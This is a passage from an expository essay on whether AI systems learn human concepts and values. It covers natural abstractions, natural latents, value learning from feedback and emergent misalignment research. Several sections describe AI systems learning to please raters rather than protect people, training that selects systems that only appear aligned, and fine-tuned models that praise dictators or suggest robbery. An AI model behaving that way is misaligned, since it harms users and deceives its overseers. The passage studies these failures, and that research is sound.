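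If good learners sort the world by the concepts people use, larger and more capable models should be more human-like. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, using 77 models with between 100 million and 42 billion parameters. They asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more like a third, using 128 objects from THINGS. Parameter count had little effect on how human-like the answers were, although the width of some internal layers, which tends to grow with size, did help. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions were clearly more human-like. The paper also describes a 2022 comparison of more than 75 vision models, in which training data and objective mattered a great deal and size hardly at all. But some earlier studies that used three-way comparisons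 found that larger language models did better.

These results slightly favour the second explanation. Instruction training uses examples or ratings from people, so it could teach a model human categories. But it could also just make the model better at answering the question, and a model that often misunderstands the question will look less human whatever its concepts are. Similarly, a more varied picture dataset contains more human choices, but it also covers more of the world.

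The three kinds of triplet in the study by Muttenthaler and colleagues separate the explanations better. Classifiers trained on human labels did very well when two pictures came from one category and the third from another, which is the distinction they were trained to make. They did badly on broad categories, which the labels leave out. The label "poodle", for example, doesn't indicate that poodles are more like trout than like lorries. These networks could recognise many kinds of animal without having much of a concept of "animal". If any good learner had to acquire that concept because of how the world is structured, these networks should have acquired it.

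However, DINOv2, which learned from pictures without labels, did best of the untrained models on broad categories. Its 57% must come from the pictures or from the way people chose and framed them.

The extra training also made the students more similar to one another. Models trained in different ways had quite different representations at first, but agreed much more afterwards because they had all moved towards the human hierarchy of categories. Networks can evidently converge because they share a human source. But the students' better performance elsewhere suggests that human categories are useful for more than imitating people, as the first explanation predicts. This support is limited because the tests count an answer as correct when it matches a category that people devised.

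The clearest examples of models learning structure from the world are physical, such as the arrangement of colours that Huh and colleagues recovered from photographs, or the similar ways that models of materials represent atoms. It's much less obvious that models would learn a concept like furniture this way.

Neither explanation implies that a model will share every human concept. Xu, Peng and colleagues compared models with people on about 4,442 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. Models trained only on text resembled people on features unrelated to the senses or movement, but not on sensory or movement features. Perhaps people rarely write down what it feels like to grip a pan, so a model can't copy it. A model also can't discover a part of the world that its data barely records.

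Human data probably explains more of the similarity between models' and people's broad categories, while the world itself may explain the similarity in how they represent simple physical properties. A better test would be to train networks on recordings that nobody selected or labelled, such as footage from cameras left running in a forest, and then give them the same triplets as people.

### Training without human examples

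The two explanations make different predictions about AI systems that learn less from people. Suppose a manufacturer trains a household robot from scratch by trial and error in simulated kitchens, without human text or labelled photographs. If the concepts come from the world, the robot should still learn to distinguish pans from plates and burns from splashes. If they come from people, it might learn only the distinctions that affect its score. A robot that loses points for broken plates would have a concept of fragility, but it might not learn to tell a guest from a coat stand if confusing them lost it no points.

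Whether a robot trained in simulation learned social concepts would depend largely on whether the simulation included people. Knowing that hosts treat guests differently from intruders would help it predict what happens at dinner, but not what happens in an empty kitchen. So even if the first explanation is right, models may learn social concepts less reliably than physical ones, because fewer kinds of training require them.

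Under either explanation, the robot would start with human concepts if it were built on a language model. Later training should tend to reinforce the concepts that also help with the new task, but those that came only from the text could fade or change once nothing in training depended on them.

There is much less evidence about social and abstract concepts than about objects. THINGS covers objects such as lions and banjos, but not social concepts such as promises and insults. Studdiford and colleagues repeated their analysis with 213 abstract emotion words and report that the results held, but a language model could have learned how people relate "grief" to "shame" from what people write about those emotions.

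With social concepts, it also matters whose judgements the model learns. Muttenthaler and colleagues caution that people's representations may vary systematically between individuals and cultures. Few people would dispute that a tapir is more like a sheep than a cake, but they are more likely to disagree about whether refusing a second helping is more like a compliment or an insult. A robot trained on one group's answers could misjudge guests from another.

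## Are human values among the concepts a machine would learn?

The argument's third premise is about concepts harder than telling a person from an object, such as harm, fairness and whatever people mean by "human values". A capable learner would probably form concepts of many things people value, such as friends and health. Whether it would also form concepts of the values themselves is much more doubtful, and John Wentworth, who developed the best-known theory on the subject, is agnostic about it.

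### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth expects many kinds of mind to share *natural abstractions*, which are compact summaries of parts of the world. A gear, for example, contains an enormous number of jiggling atoms, but a single number, the angle it has turned, is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do.

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims:

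- *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds all the information that matters far away from it.
- *Human-compatibility*: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- *Convergence*: a wide variety of learners find and use approximately the same summaries.

Wentworth expects such small summaries mainly because noise destroys most details. Suppose some balls are bouncing around in a box without losing energy. Any error about where a ball started grows with every collision, so an observer soon can't tell where the balls are. But the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same, so the observer can still use these to make predictions. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth describes a more general result, the *telephone theorem*. In a world where things directly affect only their neighbours,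 information survives over a long distance only if each step passes it on almost perfectly. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) gives a formal proof but also criticises the project's progress and its relevance to alignment.

Wentworth considers abstractability and human-compatibility empirical claims. He proposed testing them by simulating a realistic system in detail, calculating which information reaches distant parts of it, and checking whether people would recognise the result. He eventually wanted to build an "abstraction thermometer", a tool that anyone could point at an environment to list its natural abstractions. Convergence is partly a mathematical claim, and the comparisons between networks in earlier sections are also relevant to it.

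The theory works best for physical objects. Wentworth concedes that it can't yet handle mathematical ideas, such as the algebraic concept of a group, which don't spread from one place to another. This limit could matter for values, because a concept like fairness might owe some of its appeal to the logic of bargaining and cooperation, which would be the same anywhere.

### Two conditions on a concept

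Two people can make the same predictions while explaining the world in different ways, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when two such explanations must still share a concept.

Their theory is about *latent variables*, which are quantities that a model uses to explain its data but that aren't in the data. The temperature of a gas is a latent variable for someone who can only observe molecules. Given two separate parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as two distant pockets of the same gas, a latent variable $\Lambda$ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions.

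*Mediation* means that $\Lambda$ accounts for everything the two parts have in common. Once you know $\Lambda$, observing one part tells you nothing more about the other:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

*Redundancy* means that you could work out $\Lambda$ from either part alone:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \le \varepsilon.$$

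Here $H$ is the uncertainty that remains, measured in bits. A fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty. In the exact version of the condition, $\varepsilon$ is zero, but in practice it only has to be small.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions. You can measure it from either pocket of gas, and once you know it, you can't use the positions of the molecules in one pocket to predict those in the other.

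### A coin flipped two thousand times

Suppose a coin's bias, its chance of landing heads, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Someone flips the coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times.

If the first batch contains 700 heads, you should expect roughly 700 in the second. But if you already knew that the bias was 0.7, you would learn nothing more about the second batch from the first. The bias therefore satisfies mediation exactly. It also nearly satisfies redundancy. With a bias of 0.7, about two-thirds of batches will have between 685 and 715 heads, so you can estimate the bias to within a couple of percentage points from either batch. The bias is approximately a natural latent, up to the precision that a thousand flips allow.

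Whether heads or tails came up more often is a cruder concept. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that after seeing one batch, you would have on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the other. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. If the bias is 0.51, the more common side will differ between the two batches more than a third of the time, but with a bias of 0.7 it practically never will.

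The winning side is therefore nearly redundant, but it does not satisfy mediation. If you know only that heads won, seeing 900 heads in the first batch should still make you expect about 900 in the second.

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem connects the two conditions. If $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation and some other variable $\Lambda'$ satisfies redundancy, then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$, give or take the errors in the two conditions:

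$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

For the coin, the mediation error is zero and the redundancy error is 0.058, so knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winning side. A more careful proof halves this bound. The two batches are related only through the bias, so if each batch alone reveals which side tends to win, the bias must reveal it too.

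The same holds for variables less familiar than the bias. A machine might have no concept of a biased coin and represent only how the metal is distributed inside the coin. If that distribution determines how the coin tends to land, then the two batches are independent given the distribution. By the theorem, the machine's variable must then almost determine which side wins, even if the machine has never needed to compute this.

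### When two minds can translate

Wentworth and Lorell apply this theorem to two agents, Alice and Bob, who have separate models of the same world. Alice wants a guarantee that her concept is a function of Bob's, whatever concepts Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee if and only if her latent variable is natural. If Bob's is also natural, each variable determines the other.

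A short proof shows that no weaker condition is enough. Bob can use $X_1$ itself as his latent variable, because once he knows $X_1$, observing it again tells him nothing more about $X_2$. He could also use $X_2$. For Alice's concept to be a function of Bob's in both cases, she must be able to recover it from $X_1$ alone and from $X_2$ alone, which is the redundancy condition. Alice's variable must also satisfy mediation from the start. Otherwise, as a reader noted in the LessWrong discussion of *Natural Latents*, it could be a constant, which anyone can "translate" because it contains no information.

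The guarantee has several conditions. Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about the two parts of the world:

$$P_{\text{Alice}}(X_1, X_2) = P_{\text{Bob}}(X_1, X_2).$$

They may disagree about everything else. They must also divide the world into the same two parts, and Bob's latent variable must fully explain how those parts are related.

These conditions are easier to meet for a coin than for cruelty. Suppose $X_1$ is what people say at a dinner party and $X_2$ is how the guests treat one another afterwards. If the host and his robot disagree about which remarks will end a friendship, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the robot has any counterpart to the host's concept of a cruel remark. There may also be no natural latent. An exact one exists only when either part alone is enough to determine some shared quantity and the parts are otherwise independent, and many pairs of things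 don't meet that condition.

Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that a translation exists, and the translation could be very long. Part of ARC's worry therefore remains, because training might still produce a human simulator instead of an honest reporter whenever translation is complicated. The theorem also doesn't show that a learner will represent the natural latent as a separate concept, and Wentworth and Lorell have only an informal argument that it will. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains how two parts of the world are related, so a system with limited capacity should tend to represent it. It is also the largest variable that appears in both parts, so a system that can't rely on any single input should tend to represent it too. This argument is plausible, but nobody has proved that "friend" or "fairness" meets the conditions for a natural latent.

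### The pointers problem

Wentworth became interested in natural abstractions partly because of a puzzle about what people's values refer to. The host of the dinner party wants his guests to be happy, not just to look happy, since a smile may hide a burnt hand. But he can't observe their happiness directly. It is a latent variable in his own model of the world.

*The Pointers Problem* sets this out for an idealised person who always chooses the action with the best expected outcome. Such a person picks the action $a$ that maximises

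$$E[\,u(Z) \mid a\,],$$

where $Z$ stands for the latent variables in the person's model, such as other people's happiness, and $u$ measures how much the person values each possible state of them. The expectation is only the person's *estimate* of how well things will go. What the person wants is for $u(Z)$ itself to be high. An AI system that tries to help therefore has to work out what the variables in $Z$ correspond to in the real world or in its own model, if they correspond to anything.

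If a system mistakes the estimate for the real thing, it can go badly wrong. In the essay's example, an AI system shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. Some of the worlds include a genocide in a distant country, but most of the pictures don't show it. The person gives low rankings only to worlds where mass graves appear in the news, and the system concludes that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

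Asking people to rank actions instead of pictures doesn't solve the problem, because people can't predict everything an action will lead to. Some actions may not even fit into their model of the world, just as genetic engineering would not have fit into a medieval person's. Watching people's behavior doesn't solve it either. Most of us care whether strangers we will never meet are happy, but nothing we do affects those strangers, so our choices can't reveal that we care.

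Some of the things people value may not exist. For example, a man may want the ghosts in his house to be content. A robot that adopts his model of the world will be wrong about the world, but if it keeps its own model, nothing in that model will correspond to what he wants. One reply to the essay suggests that the robot should learn how people would want to handle such cases, since people often discover that something they cared about never existed.

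Natural abstractions would solve the more ordinary cases. A tree is a pattern that occurs in many places, and examining one tree helps predict what others will be like. A machine with a very different model of the world could notice the same pattern, so a person's word "tree" would refer to something definite. If guests, pain and friendship are patterns of this kind too, the robot can find out what its owner's values are about.

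### The objects of values and the values themselves

Wentworth endorses this version of the premise. He thinks the *inputs* to human values, the variables in $Z$, are natural abstractions. That doesn't imply that the function $u$ is one.

Understanding what a person cares about doesn't settle how that person would weigh those concerns against one another. For example, a robot serving dinner may understand that its owner cares about his guests' health, about treating them fairly and about old friends. It still has to decide whether to give the last portion to the guest who is hungriest, the one who has been waiting longest or the one who has known the owner since school.

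Wentworth's estimates are easy to misread without this distinction. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), he asked whether a powerful enough learner would "learn human values", and what that would mean. He put the probability of something like this at about 70%, and at least one summary took him to mean human values themselves. Commenting on another summary, published in December 2021, he explained that the 70% was for the natural abstraction hypothesis being true *and* the inputs to human values being natural abstractions. He had since raised it to at least 85%. He was less certain whether human values themselves were a natural abstraction, and he has since called himself agnostic and admitted that the 2020 essay explained the distinction badly. These numbers are personal judgements rather than calculated probabilities.

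He thinks niceness and cooperation are more likely than "human values" to be natural abstractions, though he isn't very confident of that either. Even these concepts might be natural only in a world populated mainly by human minds.

An analogy from the online debate about his work illustrates two possible meanings of "natural". Many alien civilisations would probably come up with the concept of a sphere on their own. Almost none would come up with the exact shape of a human body, but any that lived among people would soon need a concept of it. Human values are probably more like the body, because a machine would need a concept of them only if it had to predict people.

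The argument from shared concepts may need only the weaker kind of naturalness. Aliens would lack a concept of human values, which matters a great deal to anyone who hopes that intelligent machines will arrive at human values by themselves, but not to developers who want to find the concept inside a model and direct the model's training towards it.

### Why values might not be natural

One objection is that values depend too much on human history. A reader commenting on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* argues that a learner can recover a concept from the world only if the concept depends mainly on the thing it describes. The concept of a tree plausibly does. Justice may have a core that follows from game theory, but people's ideas of it also depend on complicated social instincts, which evolved through a long and partly accidental history. If that history had gone a little differently,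 people might have different instincts about revenge, rank and sharing. A machine couldn't deduce which instincts people have from general facts about the world.

Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, draw a more troubling conclusion from the same history. According to *evolutionary debunking arguments*, we have reason to distrust at least some of our values because of how natural selection shaped them. Dale and Saad argue that almost any approach to alignment has to deal with these arguments, and that humanity's moral record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. If they are right, finding an accurate concept of what people value would not be enough, because people might not want an AI to learn some of their values, such as an inherited suspicion of outsiders.

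Another objection is that many different moralities are coherent, so a learner would have no reason to settle on ours. One household might serve its guests in order of age and another might draw lots, and neither would be mistaken about the world. A participant in the online debate expects most concepts to be natural abstractions but makes an exception for morality, because an unlimited number of moral systems seem equally valid.

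People's purposes also affect where they draw the boundaries of a concept. In another comment on the 2021 essay, a reader describes how American law once treated a landowner as owning everything above his land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, this would have let landowners forbid flights. People valued fast travel, so the law changed what owning land meant. A machine with different purposes might have put the boundary elsewhere.

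This problem is likely to be worse for complicated concepts. If a summary is small enough to keep in full, the learner's purpose doesn't matter. If it is too big, the learner has to drop part of it, and which part depends on that purpose. Human values may well be too big to keep in full. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth imagines asking an AI system for a new material. You would also want it not to cover the Earth in solar panels to power the process, but you would probably not think to mention that, and the list of such unstated wishes is endless. He adds that people are often wrong about what they like, even about their favourite food. Their choices are also inconsistent, so there may be no single function $u$ for a machine to find.

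A machine may also lack the experiences that some values depend on. *Abstractions are not Natural* imagines two systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. If only the first developed a concept of blue, most people would attribute this to the cameras and wouldn't count it as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis. But by the same reasoning, a machine that had no concept of loneliness because it had never been lonely wouldn't count as evidence against the hypothesis either. The more exceptions like these the hypothesis allows, the less it predicts about machines that differ from us.

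Wentworth suspects that much of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky comes from these points. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he guesses that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and expects AI systems to have alien concepts, at least where it matters.

### Learning values from a few examples

Defenders of the hypothesis reply that people learn complicated concepts from very little evidence. A baby can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. Wentworth estimates in the AXRP interview that there are about $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$ ways to sort one-megabyte images into apples and everything else, so a learner that considered all of them equally likely would need around $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ examples. Babies must therefore start with strong expectations about which distinctions are worth naming.

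Wentworth's explanation is that natural abstractions are *discrete*, meaning there are gaps between them. On this view, two people who both have the concept of snow have the same concept, even if they define the word differently or one of them also distinguishes several kinds of snow. A rough indication is then enough to pick out the right concept. If values were like this, a robot that learned "unfair" from a few quarrels over pudding would also apply the word correctly in very different situations, such as at a funeral.

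People learn one another's values from small samples. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) represents a person's values as a function that gives each outcome a value. People care about far more outcomes than their actions could reveal, so a machine has to predict the rest from a limited sample, which de Font-Reaulx calls the *value generalization problem*. He argues that human values are less complex than they seem because they have a generative structure. Some values follow from others, and those don't have to be learned one at a time. For example, if a guest refuses meat because she can't bear animals to suffer, her host can guess that she would rather not be given a fur hat, even if he has never seen her make a choice about fur.

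This is good evidence that values have a learnable structure, but people have an advantage over machines in learning them. The host shares most of the guest's instincts and can ask himself how he would feel in her place. The baby's head start with apples may come from how the world is organised, as Wentworth supposes, but a head start with values may come from having the same kind of mind. A language model would have to make up for this with data, which is plentiful because people write constantly about what they want and resent.

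The best reply to the objection from history is that accidental concepts can become natural once they affect enough of the world. If a single tree were all that remained of the Earth, most of its DNA would be useless for predicting anything far away, but in a world full of related trees, the same sequence helps predict a great deal. Human ideas about justice may be accidents of evolution, but they now influence wages, prison sentences and wars. A system with no representation of them would be seriously disadvantaged in predicting human affairs. This reply also helps with the objection that many moralities are coherent, because a machine can learn which ones people hold.

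Complexity may be less of an obstacle than it looks, because people can refer to things they can't fully describe. They can talk about the DNA that trees share, and learn facts about it, without knowing the sequence. The discovery that wood is made of cells didn't make people doubt that it came from trees. Similarly, "what this host would want if he understood the situation" could refer to something definite even if nobody could write it down.

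These replies make it likely that a machine trained on human data will have a concept of what people value, but they only support a concept for predicting people. A comment in the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* raises this point about ideas that involve people reflecting on themselves, such as human values. Different machines might all need such an idea to model humans, but they could use it in their own thinking very differently from how humans do.

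### Recognising a moral concept in a language model

A language model can say that stealing from a guest is wrong, and most people would agree, but this agreement is weak evidence that the model and people share a concept. The model's concept of harm could depend on words that usually accompany harm, such as "screamed" or "knife", just as a vision network's "animal" dimension also responded to cages.

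A simple way to check whether a model has learned a human moral concept is to reword a story and see if its verdict changes. Suppose a host deliberately leaves a guest's allergy out of the instructions to the cook. The model's verdict should be the same whether the story calls this "forgetting to mention it on purpose" or "letting nature take its course". It should change when a small detail makes a moral difference, such as the host not knowing about the allergy. A model that fails either test has learned something that overlaps with the human concept but doesn't match it.

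A more demanding test is whether a model learns how values relate to one another. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed that basic human values form a circle. Neighbouring values, such as caring for those close to you and caring for everyone, tend to go together, while values on opposite sides, such as concern for others and the pursuit of power, tend to conflict. A model that had learned this structure would make the same trade-offs, so pushing it towards power should make it give less weight to other people's welfare. Finding the circle in the model's internal activity as well as in its answers would be better evidence than finding it in the answers alone, since its training data probably included Schwartz's theory and it could reproduce the circle on request.

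Cultural differences make the results harder to interpret, because averaging everyone's answers might produce a morality that nobody holds. To have a good concept of human values, a machine would have to represent these disagreements, including the fact that the same joke can delight one person and insult another.

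## Do shared concepts make values easier to instil by training?

Shared concepts probably make values easier to instil by training. Learners with human-like concepts generalise better from a few examples of what people value, and brief fine-tuning can bring out a concept that a model already has. But training can just as easily bring out the wrong concept, including one that closely resembles the intended value.

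### Inferring preferences from someone who missed a door

Suppose the host of the dinner party walks outside and round the house whenever he fetches wine, because he doesn't know the pantry door is unlocked. His robot has the correct information about the door, so if it learns his preferences by watching him, it may infer that he enjoys the walk.

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) studies this kind of mistake. In its example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food place. She can reach the bakery only by walking through a building that is unlocked, but she thinks it is locked, so she buys fast food. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will infer that she prefers fast food.

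The usual way to infer preferences from behaviour is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for the preferences that would make someone's actions sensible. It normally assumes that the person plans with an accurate picture of the world. Rane and colleagues dropped this assumption. Given a path $\zeta$, their observer estimates the person's preferences $R$ together with the person's own simplified picture of the world, $\tilde T$:

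$$P(R,\tilde T\mid \zeta)\;\propto\;P(\zeta\mid R,\tilde T)\,P(R,\tilde T).$$

They compared this observer with the usual kind in three small mazes. Each maze had a pink goal, a yellow goal and solid-looking blocks, some of which had passable notches. In the hard case, a simulated walker preferred pink but didn't know about the notches. She could reach pink in only one maze, so she went to yellow in the other two. The usual observer concluded with great confidence that she preferred yellow, while the new one correctly concluded that she preferred pink. The two did about equally well when the walker knew about the notches.

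One hundred people then watched the same paths. In the hard case, 70% correctly inferred the walker's preference, compared with 98–99% in the other three cases. People evidently consider what someone knows when guessing what that person wants, though not perfectly.

The paper also gives an upper limit on how much the usual observer's error could cost. The gap in long-run reward between policies learned with and without modelling the person's picture is at most

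$$\frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\,\lVert T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde T(\cdot\mid s,a)\rVert_1 .$$

Here $T$ is how the world really responds to action $a$ in situation $s$, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a single step, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, sets how much later rewards count. Rane and colleagues stress how fast this limit grows with the mismatch and with $\gamma$, but a high limit doesn't make a large loss likely. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards lie between −1 and 1, long-run reward lies between −10 and 10, so no gap can exceed 20. Mistaking a notch for a wall makes the mismatch 2, the largest possible, and the formula then gives a limit of 180. For mazes like these, the limit rules out no possible loss, and the simulations are better evidence.

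They are also very simple. The observer chose between two goals and two pictures of the maze, and the researchers made sure the right answer was among them. Nobody can give a household robot a complete list of what its owner might want or might have failed to notice. The experiment shows that a machine needs to know which concepts people are using, which is easier if it has those concepts too. But it doesn't test a machine that lacks them, because the person was the one missing a concept.

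### Fifty actions and ten kinds of value

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether human-like representations help a learner that gets direct feedback. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a nice cup of coffee. Volunteers rated each action from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality, honesty, fairness and compassion. Other volunteers rated how similar the actions were to one another.

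The learner was a simple program with a fixed table of similarities between actions. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose one of ten actions and received a reward close to that action's human rating. While learning, it could choose from only 25 of the 50 actions. It then had to choose among the other 25 without feedback, so it could only estimate their ratings from those of similar actions.

The guess is roughly an average of known scores, weighted by similarity. Suppose the learner has learned scores of 10 for stealing a quarter and 80 for paying for coffee, and now has to guess the score for refusing to pay a taxi driver. If its table gives this a similarity of 0.8 to stealing and 0.1 to buying coffee, its guess is $(0.8\times10+0.1\times80)/0.9$, or about 18. If the table instead groups actions by whether they involve a customer, with similarities of 0.2 and 0.7, the guess is about 64, and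 the learner refuses to pay.

Wynn and colleagues took the similarity tables from 20 language models and embedding models. None was very human-like, with correlations with people's similarity ratings ranging from 0.06 to 0.40. Still, the more human-like tables led to better choices. For morality, tables more like people's tended to lead to new actions with higher average ratings (a correlation of 0.63) and to fewer bad actions, meaning those rated below 50 (−0.69).

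A control experiment shows how large the effect can be. It compared people's own similarity ratings with a table based on something irrelevant, the length of each description:

| Value | Similarities based on | Bad choices per 1,000 while learning | Bad choices per 1,000 among new actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | people's ratings | 38 | 18 |
| Morality | length of description | 594 | 438 |
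| Fairness | people's ratings | 15 | 3 |
| Fairness | length of description | 530 | 430 |
| Compassion | people's ratings | 57 | 410 |
| Compassion | length of description | 650 | 562 |

The learner did badly at judging how compassionate new actions were, even when it was given people's own judgments of which actions are alike. Those judgments were apparently not enough to predict which actions people find compassionate.

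The evidence that human-like learners are also safer *while* they learn is weaker. Across the 20 models, those with more human-like tables earned higher average ratings during learning, but they made slightly more bad choices on morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty. Wynn and colleagues explain that most of these bad choices were actions rated just under 50, and that the more human-like learners chose far fewer terrible actions. Difficulty was the only one of the ten scales on which likeness to people gave no reliable benefit with new actions, perhaps because how difficult an action is depends so much on who is doing it.

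Wynn and colleagues also gave nine chat models a text version of the task. Most of them averaged less than one immoral choice in the whole learning phase, so the test was too easy to reveal much about them.

Both experiments support the modest claim that shared concepts reduce the feedback a learner needs. But both took the hardest part for granted, that the feedback is correct, so neither shows what happens when it is slightly wrong. In the repeated-choice task, known as a bandit task, the human rating was itself the value to be learned, so pleasing the raters was always the same as doing the right thing. The mazes had no raters.

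### How training might find values by accident

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* is about that situation. He assumes that any data people collect about what they want will be an imperfect proxy for it, and asks whether training on that data could still produce a model that aims for what they actually want.

His scenario has two stages, much like pretraining and fine-tuning. First, a network learns to predict the world and, with luck, ends up with a simple internal representation of human values. Then developers train a second system on feedback about what people want and give it access to the first network. The quickest way for the second system to score well is to use the first network's representation of values, and human values would then serve as a stand-in for the developers' flawed measure of them.

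This works only if the data are good enough for the system to learn that human values are a useful guide, but too noisy for it to discover how the data were collected. If it discovered that, it could do better by predicting the raters' judgments, including their mistakes. Wentworth warns that it may be impossible to meet both conditions, and he expects most training objectives to fail to do so. Developers could try many objectives and keep the systems that seem to behave well, but this would also favour systems that only appear to. He considers this kind of deception, which needn't be deliberate, the main way the plan would fail.

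His estimate of about 10% combines a 70% chance that predictive training produces a simple representation of values with a 10–20% chance that the second stage then latches on to it, which gives 7–14%. He put the chance of lasting success at perhaps half of that, since someone would still have to align the next generation of systems. If the plan did work, he thinks it would work unusually well, because the system would pursue real values instead of an approximation and wouldn't pass growing errors on to its successors. However, nobody could be sure that it had worked.

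In the discussion below the essay, Wentworth writes that he is much less confident that human values are natural abstractions than that their inputs are, because values vary more between cultures than ideas of what counts as a tree do. This leaves a gap in the original calculation, since the second stage needs the values as well as their inputs. He also argues there that his scenario requires only that values take little extra information to describe once a system has learned many other concepts, so they don't have to be stored as a single concept.

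One reviewer of the essay compares the second stage to a stranger who shares no language with you pointing at two power sockets. You would assume the stranger means sockets, not places where one shouldn't put a screwdriver. The reviewer accepts that future systems will probably have many of our concepts but thinks 10% is much too high. In the reviewer's view, "human values", as commonly used, is full of contradictions, and a machine that maximised it might produce many displays of virtue but do little good. Another reviewer doubts that alignment will happen by default but considers the idea promising as a deliberate technique, since a system that has already learned to predict the world should need fewer labelled examples of what people want.

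### Twenty bits for the value and twenty for the proxy

Some invented numbers illustrate how large that saving could be. Suppose pretraining has left the robot's network with about a million concepts. Picking one of them takes about 20 yes-or-no answers, or 20 bits, because $2^{20}$ is roughly a million. Specifying human values from scratch, with all their exceptions, might take 100,000 bits. A rater's yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit, so training would need at least 100,000 labels to build the concept from scratch. If the network already had the concept, 20 well-chosen labels could in principle pick it out.

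Unfortunately, "what raters approve" is probably among the million concepts too, because a network trained on a great deal of text about people will have learned what pleases them and what fools them. Specifying that concept also takes 20 bits, so neither of the two is favoured at the start, and the labels determine which one the network learns.

Most labels won't help, because guests are usually safe when the raters are happy. Suppose, though, that in 100 of the training dinners a guest gets hurt where no rater can see, and the raters give full marks. If the network allows for a 1% error rate in the labels, each of these full marks has a 99% chance of occurring if the goal is approval and a 1% chance if it is the guests' welfare. Each label therefore favours approval by

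$$\log_2\frac{0.99}{0.01}\approx 6.6\ \text{bits},$$

and all 100 favour it by about 660. Adding the cost of specifying each goal to the cost of explaining those labels gives:

| Goal | Bits to specify it | Bits to explain the 100 labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' approval, already stored | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| Guests' welfare, already stored | 20 | 664 | 684 |
| Guests' welfare, from scratch | 100,000 | 664 | 100,664 |

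The shared concept reduces the number of bits needed to specify welfare by a factor of about 150, but training still favours approval. Making approval harder to specify wouldn't help much. If approval took 40 bits to specify instead of 20, four misleading labels would cancel the difference.

The effect of the raters' mistakes depends on whether they follow a pattern. Wentworth's window covers random mistakes, such as a rater occasionally pressing the wrong button. Neither welfare nor approval predicts when these will happen, so neither concept gains an advantage. But if the raters miss every injury under the table, approval predicts their marks better than welfare does, and more data from the same raters will strengthen the evidence for approval.

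The same arithmetic works in the other direction. If the raters checked under the table and marked those 100 dinners down, the labels would favour welfare by 660 bits. A developer who knows how approval and welfare differ can therefore correct the problem with fairly few labels. But people can supply such labels only where they can find out what happened, and in ARC's story of the diamond and the tampered camera, they can't.

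Real training works by adjusting a network a little at a time, not by counting bits. It may strengthen several concepts at once, and may favour whichever concept is already most active. So it helps to look at what fine-tuning does to concepts that a model already has.

### From insecure code to praise for dictators

The best evidence that fine-tuning selects existing concepts comes from experiments that made models behave worse. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and other language models on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained security holes. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), this didn't happen when the code was secure, or when the training data presented the same flawed code as teaching material.

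The code in that last control was nearly the same, but the data implied a different sort of author. The model may have learned less about code than about the kind of character who writes it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for that character inside GPT-4o. They first showed that the effect doesn't depend on code. They fine-tuned separate versions of the model, each on bad advice in one of eight areas, such as health, law or car maintenance, and every version became broadly misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, the version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

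They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks down a model's activity into a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. They built the dictionary from the kind of text GPT-4o had seen in pretraining, so its features reflect concepts the model could have learned before the training on bad advice. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after that training, and tested each by turning it up or down.

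Ten of these features had strong effects. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the misaligned versions behave better. Several others relate to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model many characters, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them. Those characters also do many other bad things, so the model starts doing them too.

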